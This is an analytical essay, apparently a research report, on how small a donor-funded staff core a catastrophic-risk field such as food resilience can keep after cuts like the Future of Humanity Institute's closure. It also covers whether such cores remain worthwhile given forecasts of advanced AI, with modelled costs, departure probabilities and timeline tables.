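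It is least certain how well FHI's relationships have survived. FHI had advised the British Parliament and the United Nations, and former staff who work on policy can keep such contacts in their new jobs. Researchers working on different hazards no longer see each other daily in the same offices. They can stay friends and write papers together, but newcomers no longer have one place to meet them all.

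Nobody chose a core for FHI. The faculty let staff numbers fall and then reduced them to zero. The Centre for the Governance of AI came closest to being a core, because it left the university with a team, a research programme and its donors three years before FHI closed. However, it continued only one of FHI's subjects.

Research on existential risk has so far continued without FHI. By 2024 other institutes were also doing it, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Research on food resilience has not spread in the same way. If ALLFED closed, no other institute would employ several of its researchers to plan for a global food failure.

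## How small a core can be

MacArthur, ALLFED and Oxford made their cuts without working out how few people a field can keep and still grow again. In the break-even rule, the saving at recall (S) and the upkeep (m) both depend on the size of the core. The minimum viable core is the smallest one for which S times the yearly chance of recall (p) is at least m.

The cost of a core rises steadily with each salary, but the amount it saves a donor who later rebuilds the field probably does not. One or two people can answer questions about the old work, but they cannot teach subjects they never learned, so the donor would still have to rebuild nearly everything. Beyond that, each new member adds a lot to the saving until the core covers all the main specialties and could start work in every subject at once. After that, extra people mostly duplicate existing skills, and the saving levels off.

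The figures below are hypothetical. Each person costs $80,000 a year, the chance of recall is 3% a year, and the saving levels off at about $40 million.

| People in the core | Saving at recall | Expected saving per year | Upkeep per year | Net per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $1m | $0.03m | $0.16m | −$0.13m |
| 5 | $8m | $0.24m | $0.40m | −$0.16m |
| 8 | $25m | $0.75m | $0.64m | +$0.11m |
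| 10 | $34m | $1.02m | $0.80m | +$0.22m |
| 15 | $39m | $1.17m | $1.20m | −$0.03m |
| 20 | $40m | $1.20m | $1.60m | −$0.40m |

Here the minimum viable core is about seven people and the best size is about ten. A core of two or five people costs more than it is expected to save, so closing the field would be better unless the work they do in the meantime is worth the difference. A donor who can afford only five would do better to find the money for a few more or stop. Cutting in stages is risky because a donor who sees that going from 20 people to ten improved matters might halve the team again, leaving it too small to repay its cost.

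RAND's simulation of submarine designers shows no such slow start. At Newport News, every size of core tested was cheaper than keeping no extra staff. But RAND assumed that the shipyards could rebuild no matter how low their staffing fell, so the simulation could not have revealed a core too small to work. The evidence for a lower limit is less direct, beginning with what happens to a small group as people leave.

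### Losing specialties as people leave

Suppose a field needs eight specialties, people leave at a rate of 10% a year, and the donor replaces nobody for five years. Each person has about a 61% chance of still being there at the end, so a specialty with one holder has a 39% chance of being lost. (This assumes people can leave at any time. Counting departures once a year gives 41%.) A specialty with two holders is lost only if both leave, and the chance of that is 39% of 39%, or 15%. The chance of keeping all eight specialties is the chance of keeping one, raised to the eighth power.

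| Holders of each specialty | People in the core | Chance of losing a given specialty | Chance of keeping all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 39% | 2% |
| 2 | 16 | 15% | 26% |
| 3 | 24 | 6% | 60% |
| 4 | 32 | 2.4% | 82% |

The chance of an intact field, shown in the last column, rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off. The first eight people give a 2% chance, and the next three groups of eight add 24, 34 and 22 percentage points. This is one reason to expect the saving at recall to follow a similar curve.

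A field may survive losing one specialty if the donor can hire someone for it from elsewhere. The chance of keeping at least seven of the eight specialties is 11% if each has one holder, 64% with two and 92% with three. A field that needs every specialty therefore requires a considerably larger core than one that can tolerate a gap.

The rate of departure matters as much as the number of people. At 3% a year, the rate in RAND's simple example, two holders per specialty give an 85% chance of keeping all eight specialties, which is better than four holders give at 10%. Offering five-year contracts instead of one-year grants might therefore preserve a core better than hiring more people. A core that never recruits also cannot wait very long. Over ten years at 10%, even four holders per specialty give only a 25% chance of keeping all eight.

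A trainee helps if an experienced colleague stays long enough to teach them. Suppose each specialty has one expert and one trainee, who is as likely to leave as the expert and needs two years beside them before taking over. Adding the trainee cuts the chance of losing the specialty within five years from 39% to 26%. The chance of keeping all eight specialties rises only from 2% to 9%, because too many experts leave during the first two years. With two experts in each specialty, adding a trainee to each raises the chance of keeping all eight from 26% to 51%. A third expert instead of the trainee would raise it to 60%, but would probably cost more. Trainees are therefore a good addition when each specialty has two experts, but give weak protection when it has only one.

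All these figures assume that departures are independent, but they are often linked. A grant may end, a university may freeze hiring, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute, or an AI company may recruit a whole team. If there is also a 5% chance each year that everyone leaves at once, the chance of keeping all eight specialties with four holders each drops from 82% to 64%. Hiring more people at the same institution cannot raise this chance above 78%, the chance that no such event happens in five years. Dividing the holders of each specialty between two institutions would help more. If each institution had the same 5% yearly risk, independently of the other, the chance of losing both within five years would be about 5%. However, the two groups would see less of each other, and the split would make them safer only if they did not depend on the same donor.

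Some real plans leave little margin for departures. At Carderock, the Navy research centre, the proposed core of 170 people included one person for ship acquisition engineering, one for research on alternative power sources and three for submarine sails and the equipment deployed from them. At a 10% annual departure rate with no replacements, the centre would have a 63% chance of losing at least one of the two single-person specialties within five years. A large research centre can probably retrain another employee to fill the gap, but a charity of ten people usually cannot.

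### Critical mass in research groups

Universities and governments have long argued about whether research groups need a minimum size. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, tried to measure it using the results of Britain's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded the work of university groups in each discipline. They compared each group's average grade with its number of researchers.

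Kenna and Berche's explanation is that researchers improve one another's work. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so each person has more possible partners in a larger group. Average quality should therefore rise linearly with group size, as a + bN, where a reflects the individual researchers and b the benefit of working together. But nobody can work closely with an unlimited number of colleagues, so past some size the group splits into smaller circles and quality rises more slowly or not at all. For applied mathematics, Kenna and Berche found this breakpoint at about 12.5 people. Their fitted line accounts for 74% of the variation in quality among 45 groups.

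They define the critical mass as half the breakpoint because this is where a new researcher starts to add more output to a small group than to a large one. The definition has little to do with whether a group can survive. Suppose a country can pay for one more researcher in a discipline. A group below the breakpoint has a total output of N(a + bN), so one more person adds roughly a + 2bN. Above the breakpoint, quality has levelled off at a + b × (breakpoint), and a new person adds that amount. The smaller group therefore gains more if 2N is greater than the breakpoint, or N is more than half of it. If the group is smaller than that, the country would do better to place the researcher in a large group.

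| Discipline | Estimated critical mass, in researchers |
|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or fewer |
| Agriculture, veterinary and food science | 4.9 ± 1.4 |
| Economics | 5.3 ± 1.4 |
| Applied mathematics | 6.2 ± 0.9 |
| Politics and international studies | 12.5 ± 2.1 |
| Physics | 12.7 ± 2.4 |
| Geography, Earth and environmental science | 15.2 ± 1.4 |
| Medical sciences | 20.4 ± 4.0 |

The critical-mass estimates cannot establish that a food-resilience core needs five people or that a nuclear-policy core needs 12 or 13. Kenna and Berche describe groups below the critical mass as vulnerable to extinction, and *Statistics of statisticians* (2011), which applies the same method to statistics, advises such groups to grow if they want to remain viable. But the critical mass comes from the rule for placing a new researcher, not from observations of small groups dying out. The nearest thing to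 evidence of extinction is that the smallest chemistry group in the data had ten people, which Kenna and Berche interpret as a sign that most smaller ones had already petered out.

Some of the estimates are also uncertain. Computer science has three possible values, from about 6 to 25, and engineering shows no clear pattern. In agriculture and food science, the change in slope at the breakpoint is not statistically significant, so a single straight line fits the data nearly as well.

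Later work by the same researchers further weakens the idea of a threshold. In *Academic research groups* (2015), Berche, Holovatch and colleagues wrote that quality does not jump at the critical mass and that the transition is "barely noticeable". They added that citation analyses had found no evidence of a traditional threshold, below which good research is impossible.

University Alliance argued in *Funding research excellence* (2011) that quality produces size, rather than the reverse, because good groups attract money and grow. Its report examined eight subjects from the same British exercise. Quality often rose with size among the smaller groups and then levelled off, but larger groups did not publish more papers per researcher. University Alliance represented 23 universities that stood to lose if the government moved money to the largest groups. Kenna and Berche had already answered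 that if success were the main cause of growth, quality should keep rising with size until it reached the top grade, instead of levelling off earlier. Data from one year cannot establish which explanation is right. If University Alliance is right, adding three people to a weak core would do little to improve it.

In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) studied individual laboratories instead of whole departments. They collected staff numbers from 398 leaders of British biology groups, which had 7.3 members on average, and counted each group's papers over five years. A leader alone accounted for about ten papers and each additional member for about two, so a leader contributed as many papers as about five other members. There was no sign of a minimum or best size. This suggests spending a core's money on experienced people first. But the study included only leaders who stayed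 at the same institution for all five years, so it cannot show what happens to a group when its leader leaves, which is the danger a small core has to plan for.

The two studies also count different people. Kenna and Berche counted the academics whom universities submitted for assessment, mostly permanent staff, while Cook and colleagues included students and assistants. If each of the ten biologists in Kenna and Berche's critical mass led a laboratory of average size, the group would contain more than 70 people. Both studies measured the output of working groups, and neither followed a group that shrank and had to expand again years later.

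### Projects that depend on one person

Open-source software offers better evidence about what happens when experts leave, because public archives record who made each change. A project's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would put it in serious trouble. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimated it for 1,932 popular projects by finding the smallest group of people who were the main contributors to at least half the files. That group was one person in 57% of the projects and two people in another 25%.

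In 16% of the projects, all of these core developers stopped contributing at some point. Of those projects, 41% recovered by attracting at least one new core developer, usually only one. 64% of the recoveries happened within a year and another 23% in the second year. In about half of the recoveries, all the new core developers had contributed before.

A larger replication found worse results. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) studied 36,464 projects, many of them less popular, and found that 89% had lost their whole core at least once and only 27% of those had recovered. Part of the difference from the earlier result may come from the definitions. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if someone else was still changing the project at least a year later, which leaves out projects where all work stopped at once. Younger projects recovered more often in the earlier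 study and older ones in the replication, so age does not reliably predict recovery.

One capable person can evidently restart a software project, which is encouraging for a donor planning a very small core. But a software project has advantages that a closed research field lacks. Its main product is written down in full and still runs. It also has users, and 53% of the new core developers who answered a survey by Avelino and colleagues said they had stepped in because they used the software. Few people use a plan for feeding a country after a nuclear war until they urgently need it. Recoveries of software projects also became rare after the third year, and a donor might want to restart a research field after ten years.

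Former members are a more promising resource. Nourry and colleagues cite a study of 18 projects in which core developers who had left had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back. Former researchers are probably less likely to return to their field, because they may have to give up a job to do so, while software volunteers can return for an evening.

A truck factor measures how concentrated knowledge is, and concentration seems to matter. *MALTA* (2026) cites several studies in which developers were more likely to abandon projects with a low truck factor. But a truck factor does not measure the smallest team that can grow, since many projects with a truck factor of one carry on for years. It can also be wrong about who is essential. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), developers of 24 projects agreed that losing the people named for their own project would cause trouble,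 while developers of 27 disagreed, some because they thought anyone could take over.

Counting names can also make a team look safer than it is. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects, presumably including a great many personal ones. One account had made at least half the changes in 90% of them, and the figure rose to 96% after the researchers merged accounts that belonged to the same person. A donor could likewise overcount the experts in a small research field if three organisations each list the same consultant as their expert on soot in the upper atmosphere.

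Authorship is also becoming a poorer guide to what people know. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that writing code used to force people to understand it, at least for a while, but that someone who accepts code from an AI system may understand all of it or none. If a core's members use AI to extend a crop model, three names may appear on the model although nobody can say why it behaves as it does. An AI system may be able to explain the code later, but not the reasons for a choice if nobody recorded them. Wheeler offers no finished measure to replace the truck factor, but suggests looking for people who can predict what a system will do with new inputs, find where a change belongs and explain decisions that are not obvious. A donor could ask each member to do these three things once a year with a model that a colleague normally runs, then count how many succeed.

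### What earlier cores kept

The cases from defence, medicine and philanthropy differ widely in how much they kept and in whether anyone ever put it to use.

| Case | What was kept or proposed | Share of full size | Yearly upkeep | Time to expand | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric Boat designers, RAND's proposal | 800 people | at least 60% of the average design team | about $86m for the extra staff | start date known years ahead | none |
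| Carderock research centre, staff estimate | 170 people and test facilities | 49% | $55m | not estimated | none |
| F-22 fighter | tools and records | no production staff | $150,000 for 9,800 of the tools | several years | none; restart judged too expensive |
| Stinger missile | a small foreign order and old test equipment | small | covered by the order | about 30 months | 2022; slow restart |
| EU FAB vaccine plants | capacity for 325m doses a year | – | €160m | up to 12 months for one pair of contractors | none by March 2025 |
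| Emergent's Baltimore plant | building and equipment, with too few trained staff | – | about $20m | four months promised | 2020–21; contaminated vaccine |
| Three National Guard brigades | part-time soldiers | full strength on paper | – | 90 days for the first | 1990–91; none reached the Gulf |
| Medical Reserve Corps unit in Illinois | about 200 volunteers | 10% of its later peak | about $24 of federal money each | grew during the pandemic | 2020; reached about 2,000 |
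| ALLFED | perhaps ten people | about half | perhaps $800,000 | unknown | none |
| Future of Humanity Institute | a final report | no staff | almost nothing | unknown | none |

No percentage in the table works as a general rule. The Guard brigades had nearly all their soldiers but were not ready, while the Illinois unit grew tenfold from a small base. The outcomes differed mainly because of how much people had to learn before they were useful. A field that can use newcomers within weeks may manage with a tenth of its old staff, but one that takes years to train them may need half.

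The best-documented proposals, for Electric Boat and Carderock, were to keep about half or more of a full team, but they are also the least tested. Among the four cases with a real test, the two worst results came from organisations that had the equipment or the staff but too little realistic practice. That is a reason to spend part of a fixed budget on exercises, even if it means employing one fewer person.

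### Keeping people, data and contacts cheaply

People stay skilled by solving real problems, and good researchers may leave if they have none to solve. Maintaining old models only partly replaces this work, just as support work only partly replaces design work for submarine designers. A research core should therefore take on one complete project every year or two, from the first question to a briefing for officials, and let a younger member lead it. It also needs to recruit steadily, and one new trainee a year would be enough to replace normal losses in a core of ten.

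Data and models need a curator with paid hours to maintain them. An engineer interviewed for *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025) described a data-labelling tool that nobody maintained after its developer graduated. Eventually, people could install it only with a list of software versions that the engineer happened to save on a personal computer. A curator can prevent this by installing each model on a clean machine every few months, updating the most important inputs and noting why they changed.

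Asking busy specialists to do this in their spare time rarely works. In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study of a national space research centre, six of ten participants said the centre lost knowledge of past failures because developers often joined and left. Senior staff had no time to write down what they knew, and existing notes were scattered across several systems.

Preserving access takes almost no effort but is easy to forget. Of the new core developers who told Avelino and colleagues about obstacles, 19% mentioned trouble getting permission to change the project's main copy, sometimes because the previous maintainers had disappeared. A research core should give a second institution the passwords, data licences and legal right to continue the work.

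To maintain relationships, two members of the core could know the same official at each important ministry or laboratory and speak to them at least twice a year, preferably about something useful to the official. Knowing two officials at each institution would be better still. Newcomers need similar attention. When new core developers described what had helped them, they most often mentioned friendly and active project owners, so answering letters from students and former colleagues is also a way to look after future recruits.

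The largest saving comes from not employing every specialist. The Navy's centre for sonar and combat systems expected only about 5% of its budget to come from new submarine designs. Upgrades to existing submarines kept most of its people in practice, but not those who fit the systems into a new hull or develop sensors outside the hull. Carderock, which designs hulls and propulsors, had no comparable source of work. Submarine acquisition programmes supplied nearly 40% of the money for its submarine work in 2005, and RAND expected its engineers to move to other subjects when that money declined.

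A food-resilience field could divide its specialties in the same way. Suppose two of the eight, such as planning a national diet after a nuclear war and converting paper mills to produce food, exist only inside the field. The donor could employ people for those two and borrow crop modellers, climate scientists, nutritionists, trade economists and other specialists from universities and ministries. The costs below use ALLFED's figure of $80,000 per researcher, and the amount for meetings is a guess.

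| Part of the core | Arrangement | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialties found only in the field | two experts and one trainee in each | $480,000 |
| Six specialties shared with other fields | three named specialists in each, paid for a tenth of their time | $144,000 |
| Data and models | a half-time curator | $40,000 |
| Contacts | travel and meetings | $30,000 |
| Total | | $694,000 |

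Three full-time holders in all eight specialties would cost $1.92 million. The cheaper arrangement may also last longer. If the neighbouring disciplines replace people who leave, only two specialties are at risk, and the chance of keeping both for five years is about 84%, compared with 60% for the 24 full-time staff. With the extra $400,000 ALLFED asked for, a donor could pay for two experts in each of the two rare specialties and a full-time curator. This would give a 71% chance of keeping both specialties for five years, but the donor would have to find all the other specialists at recall.

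Borrowed specialists need enough practice to be useful. In a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, they could run the field's models with its permanent staff and learn how their usual assumptions fail. A crop modeller who normally studies droughts may not know which equations stop working when sunlight falls by half.

Sharing staff with a neighbouring field protects a field only if the two have different funders. A food-resilience charity that borrows its climate modeller from a nuclear-risk charity with the same main donor could lose the modeller and its main funding in the same month. A modeller on the permanent staff of a weather service would be a safer choice.

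## Whether a core is worth its cost if advanced AI may come soon

Even a core with the right people can waste money if advanced AI arrives before anyone needs them. A donor who expects advanced AI within a few years therefore has a serious case for closing the field.

### The case for closing

Campos and Ace write that "it's difficult to be AI-neutral". They would like even most biologists who share their concern for the far future to move to AI, for instance as project managers or communicators, or to study questions such as how altruism evolved.

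People who favour closing other fields often combine several arguments. If AI goes well, it will solve the other problems, and a food-resilience team is slowly doing what machines will soon do better. If it goes badly, it may kill everyone, leaving nobody to benefit from the team's work. Even if neither happens, AI may change politics and the economy so much that today's plans fail, so a donor should save the money and wait. Finally, AI safety may do more good per dollar, even if the other work remains as valuable as it is now.

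Short timelines also leave less time for other disasters to happen first. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year and advanced AI would end that danger one way or another. The chance of a nuclear war before AI arrives is 22% if AI is 50 years away, 7% if it is 15 years away and 1.5% if it is three.

### Whether AI would make other fields pointless

Advanced AI is more likely to replace a catastrophic-risk field's research than its negotiations. A very capable system would probably be good at designing drugs and modelling harvests, but most of these fields also need someone to build factories, run trials, find money and persuade governments to act. Good HIV drugs have existed for decades, yet patients still lose access to them when governments cut health budgets. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but a factory would still need months to make enough of it. Reducing nuclear arsenals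 takes the consent of rival governments, each with its own AI advisers.

The argument that AI will solve everything also applies to AI safety, since a sufficiently capable system could presumably work on that too. Supporters of AI safety answer that the danger may come before the solution. A war or a pandemic may also come before AI can offer a solution.

Work on other hazards can still be worthwhile even if AI might kill everyone. A doner who puts the chance of that at 10% still has a 90% chance of living in a world where other hazards matter. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten for AI and one in a thousand for nuclear war. The difference is a good reason to spend much more on AI, but it does not make nuclear work worthless. Under the break-even rule, a catastrophe that ends the field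 also ends spending on its upkeep, so the possibility of one has little effect on whether a core is worth keeping.

The argument for waiting until AI has changed the world favours keeping a core over closing the field. If a donor closes the field, the specialists leave, and later there may be nobody who can tell which of the old plans still work. Some of their knowledge, such as how much sunlight wheat needs, will remain true whoever runs the economy. Today's AI safety plans could also soon be out of date, because they too rely on guesses about future AI systems and the laws around them.

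Earlier predictions of total change have been wrong. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and older tools such as treaties and conventional armies stayed important. AI could still prove more disruptive than nuclear weapons, but a donor should allow for the possibility that present work will remain useful.

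Other disasters could also affect how well people manage AI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, points out that a catastrophe that killed billions could leave the survivors less democratic, less open-minded and less cooperative. Even a donor who cares only about AI therefore has some reason to want fewer wars and pandemics before it arrives.

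### When forecasters expect advanced AI

Forecasts differ partly because they refer to different milestones. In April and May 2026, a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) estimated when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system on general sale that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

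Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He also quotes much shorter timelines from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate when an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also estimate when AI will beat top experts at virtually every task and be able to automate all white-collar work.

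| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the panel | AGI as defined above | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | the same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Ord | AI able to take over and doubling the rate of progress | median 2038; 80% chance that it takes between 3 and 100 years |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | most likely 2026 or 2027 |
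| Amodei, February 2025 | AI comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people | possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces human AI researchers | likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028, on the same condition |

The panel has been too cautious so far. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. An Anthropic model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated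 it too. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

This record is a reason to expect AGI before the panel's date of 2050, though nobody can say how much earlier. A computer can check whether code passes its tests or whether a mathematical proof is valid, but much professional work can't be checked this way.

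The shortest forecasts rely heavily on a recent study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered the most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

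If the acceleration is self-reinforcing, progress could soon be extremely fast. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that AI takes over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or would fail if AI takes longer.

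These forecasts can change quickly, and they can reverse direction. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, to which Lifland and Halstead belong, published an estimate by one of its members that AI had a 60% chance of taking over coding by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. By November, the whole group expected AI to take over research as well, probably in 2027. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026* shows that only one of the forecasters it follows moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. A donor who closed and reopened fields with each shift would repeatedly pay to rebuild them, so frequent reversals are a good reason to keep a core at a steady size.

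### From a forecast to a chance of recall

The chance of recall can't be read directly from a median date for AGI. The panel's date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Multiplying the two estimates gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and about 20% by 2039. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. A median also doesn't show how widely one person's estimates can spread. In a forecast that Ord reproduces, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors and a well-known believer in short timelines, gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term but also a 24% chance of taking more than three terms. Kokotajlo has since shortened his timelines.

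The chance of recall depends on the field and the donor as well as on when advanced AI arrives. Even if AI is late, the donor may not recall the field, because the hazard might look less important by then, another organisation might be handling it well, or the donor might ignore good evidence. A nuclear crisis could also justify recall while AI is still on schedule.

Under the break-even rule, the most a donor should pay each year for the earlier hypothetical core is $140 million times the annual chance of recall. A 30% chance of recall within ten years is about 3.6% a year, if nothing else ends the arrangement first.

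| Annual chance of recall | Saving at recall | Most the donor should pay a year | Decision on a $3m core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | $140m | $5.0m | keep |
| 1% | $140m | $1.4m | close |
| 3.6%, with AI halving the saving | $70m | $2.5m | close |

A 1% chance of recall each year adds up to almost 10% over ten years, so a donor can take recall seriously and still be right to close the field. A cheaper core might be worth keeping, but only if it saved nearly as much as the more expensive one.

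A donor who expects AI soon is unlikely to recall the field before that forecast has had time to prove wrong. Suppose the donor keeps the core for five years, then reviews the decision. If advanced AI arrives first, the core closes at once and has saved nothing. Otherwise, the donor either recalls the field or closes the core. The next table shows how likely recall must be at the review for the core to break even. It assumes that AI is equally likely to arrive in any remaining year, including the four years of rebuilding that a core would save. Those four years are therefore worth less when AI is probably near. The table leaves out the discount rate, which would raise the required chances slightly.

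| Chance of advanced AI within five years | Expected upkeep | Saving from a recall | Chance of recall needed at the review | The same, if a dollar now is worth three later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14.6m | $138m | 11% | 33% |
| 30% | $12.6m | $130m | 14% | 42% |
| 70% | $8.7m | $111m | 26% | 78% |
| 90% | $5.9m | $97m | 61% | more than 100% |

In the first row, for example, the chance of reaching the review without advanced AI is 95%, and 95% of $138 million is $131 million. The expected upkeep of $14.6 million is 11% of that.

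Shorter timelines weaken the case for a core, but the donor also stops paying sooner, which partly offsets this. Raising the chance of AI within five years from 5% to 30% increases the required chance of recall by only three percentage points. A donor who accepts the panel's forecasts is close to the first row, and one who accepts Ord's one-in-five chance is between the first two. A donor who agrees with Lifland and colleagues is nearer the last two rows, at least if nobody slows AI development.

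Suppose the donor thinks that if AI is late, there is a 50% chance the field will deserve to expand and, if it does, a 50% chance that the evidence will be acted on. The chance of recall at the review is then 25%. That is well above the minimum needed in the first two rows, just below it in the third and far below it in the fourth. If a dollar now is worth three later, 25% is too low in every row. How much a dollar is worth now compared with later can therefore matter more than a large difference in timelines.

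A deliberate slowdown in AI development would lengthen the period in which other hazards matter. Lifland and colleagues exclude such a slowdown from their forecasts, while Mowshowitz thinks that companies or governments might limit the pace of development or stop it altogether. A donor who funds efforts to slow AI down has a reason to keep a core, because those efforts might succeed.

### Whether the money does more good in AI work

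Even if AI leaves the other fields' work as useful as ever, AI safety may be a better use of the money. At a 3.6% annual chance of recall, the hypothetical core is worth up to $5 million a year and costs $3 million. It stops being worthwhile if a dollar spent on AI safety now does more than about 1.7 times as much good as a dollar saved at recall. Many supporters of AI safety would say the ratio is far higher.

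However, this figure compares AI spending now with spending after a recall, not AI safety with food resilience. If a donor thinks AI safety does 100 times as much good as food resilience today, that does not mean the core's upkeep should count 100 times. The donor would recall the field only if it had come to look worth expanding, and could spend the money saved on whatever was best by then, including AI safety. The figure should therefore reflect how much more valuable AI spending is this year than in five or ten years.

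Forethought's note helps with this comparison, although it concerns only the timing of AI work. It compares how much good a person or a dollar could do if AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If this happens by 2027, donors will struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well, because organisations need time to hire and train people. If it happens in 2035, donors can increase their spending more gradually, and may be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research while humans still control them.

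Forethought also estimates how good the future would be if humans kept control. Its estimate is 30–50% higher if advanced AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a very fast transition could concentrate power in a few hands. It is also 55–90% higher for 2035 than for 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments might have more influence by 2045. These numbers are highly speculative. Forethought concludes that to prevent an AI takeover, people who can do the work immediately should probably focus on short timelines, while money has more effect on somewhat longer ones. For improving the future in other ways, timelines of more than ten years look like the best focus.

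If that is right, large donors do not need to spend every dollar on AI at once. A small donor who knows of an excellent AI project that is short of money could reasonably disagree. Donors could also invest the money now and spend it on AI work in the 2030s, so a core has to be a better use of the money than that too.

Freeing staff is a stronger reason to close a field than freeing money. If AI safety lacks skilled staff and the next two years are decisive, a talented manager in a food-resilience core might do far more good in an AI organisation. But some specialists would transfer less well than others, and the donor cannot make them move to AI safety. An expert on converting paper mills to produce food may leave for industry when the grant ends.

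Replying to Ord, one reader argued that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while the reverse is less true. This favours AI safety as the main investment. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI in the next five years at one in five, so a book that needs five years to have its effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI takes five to ten years to have its effect, it remains the best about half the time after considering AI. Ord is discussing ways to make the arrival of AI go better, but the same arithmetic applies to a research core. The risk of being overtaken by AI lowers the core's value by some fraction, which may be small.

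### Whether AI can replace the core

AI can already do much of a research team's work. It can read a field's papers and repair the field's software, and by late 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. If a food-resilience team closed and left good records, a new team could use AI to learn the subject and rebuild the models much faster than it could without AI. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* suggests that researchers can hand even unfinished research plans to later AI systems. The paper is about research on controlling AI, but the idea applies to other fields too. Using AI this way makes an archive more useful, and it reduces how much a donor saves by keeping a team instead of rebuilding it later.

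The $140 million saving consists of $60 million in rebuilding costs and four years of delay at $20 million each. Suppose AI cuts the cost of rebuilding by 80%, but officials and foreign partners still need time to get to know a new team, so the core saves three of the four years. The total saving then falls to $72 million, about half the original. At a 3.6% annual chance of recall, a $3 million core breaks even only if it saves at least $84 million, so the donor should close it.

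But AI may also make the core cheaper. If half the staff could do the same work with AI, upkeep would fall to $1.5 million, well below the $2.5 million that a saving of $70 million would justify. The smaller group would still need enough people to keep working after a few departures.

It is less clear how well AI handles open-ended work. As Lorica points out, much of METR's evidence on Anthropic comes from tasks with clear answers, so the results may not carry over to more complex work. A core's hardest tasks rarely have such answers. For example, there is no known solution to check against when planning how to feed a country after a nuclear war, and planners have to judge which findings matter most to officials.

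An AI system might update a harvest model correctly but fail to notice that the result makes no sense. An experienced member of the core could catch the mistake, which is a reason to use AI alongside such people before relying on it to replace them. But AI is improving quickly, so a donor shouldn't assume that experienced people will keep this advantage for the whole life of a core.

The donor could measure the difference every year. An outsider would give a current AI system the field's complete archive and ask it to prepare a briefing on a new problem. The core would prepare a briefing on the same problem, using AI as it normally does, and officials would judge the two without knowing who produced each one. If the officials did not prefer the core's briefing for several years in a row, the donor would have good evidence that the core's research skills no longer justified the cost.

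This test would miss information that nobody has written down. A grain trader may tell a trusted researcher how long a port's stocks would really last, or an official may explain privately why a ministry rejected a plan. AI can analyse such information only after someone obtains it. Governments may also be unwilling to discuss their weaknesses with a newly formed team, however good its software is. If the core mainly preserves trust, the donor could pay for a few well-connected people and use AI for more of the modelling.

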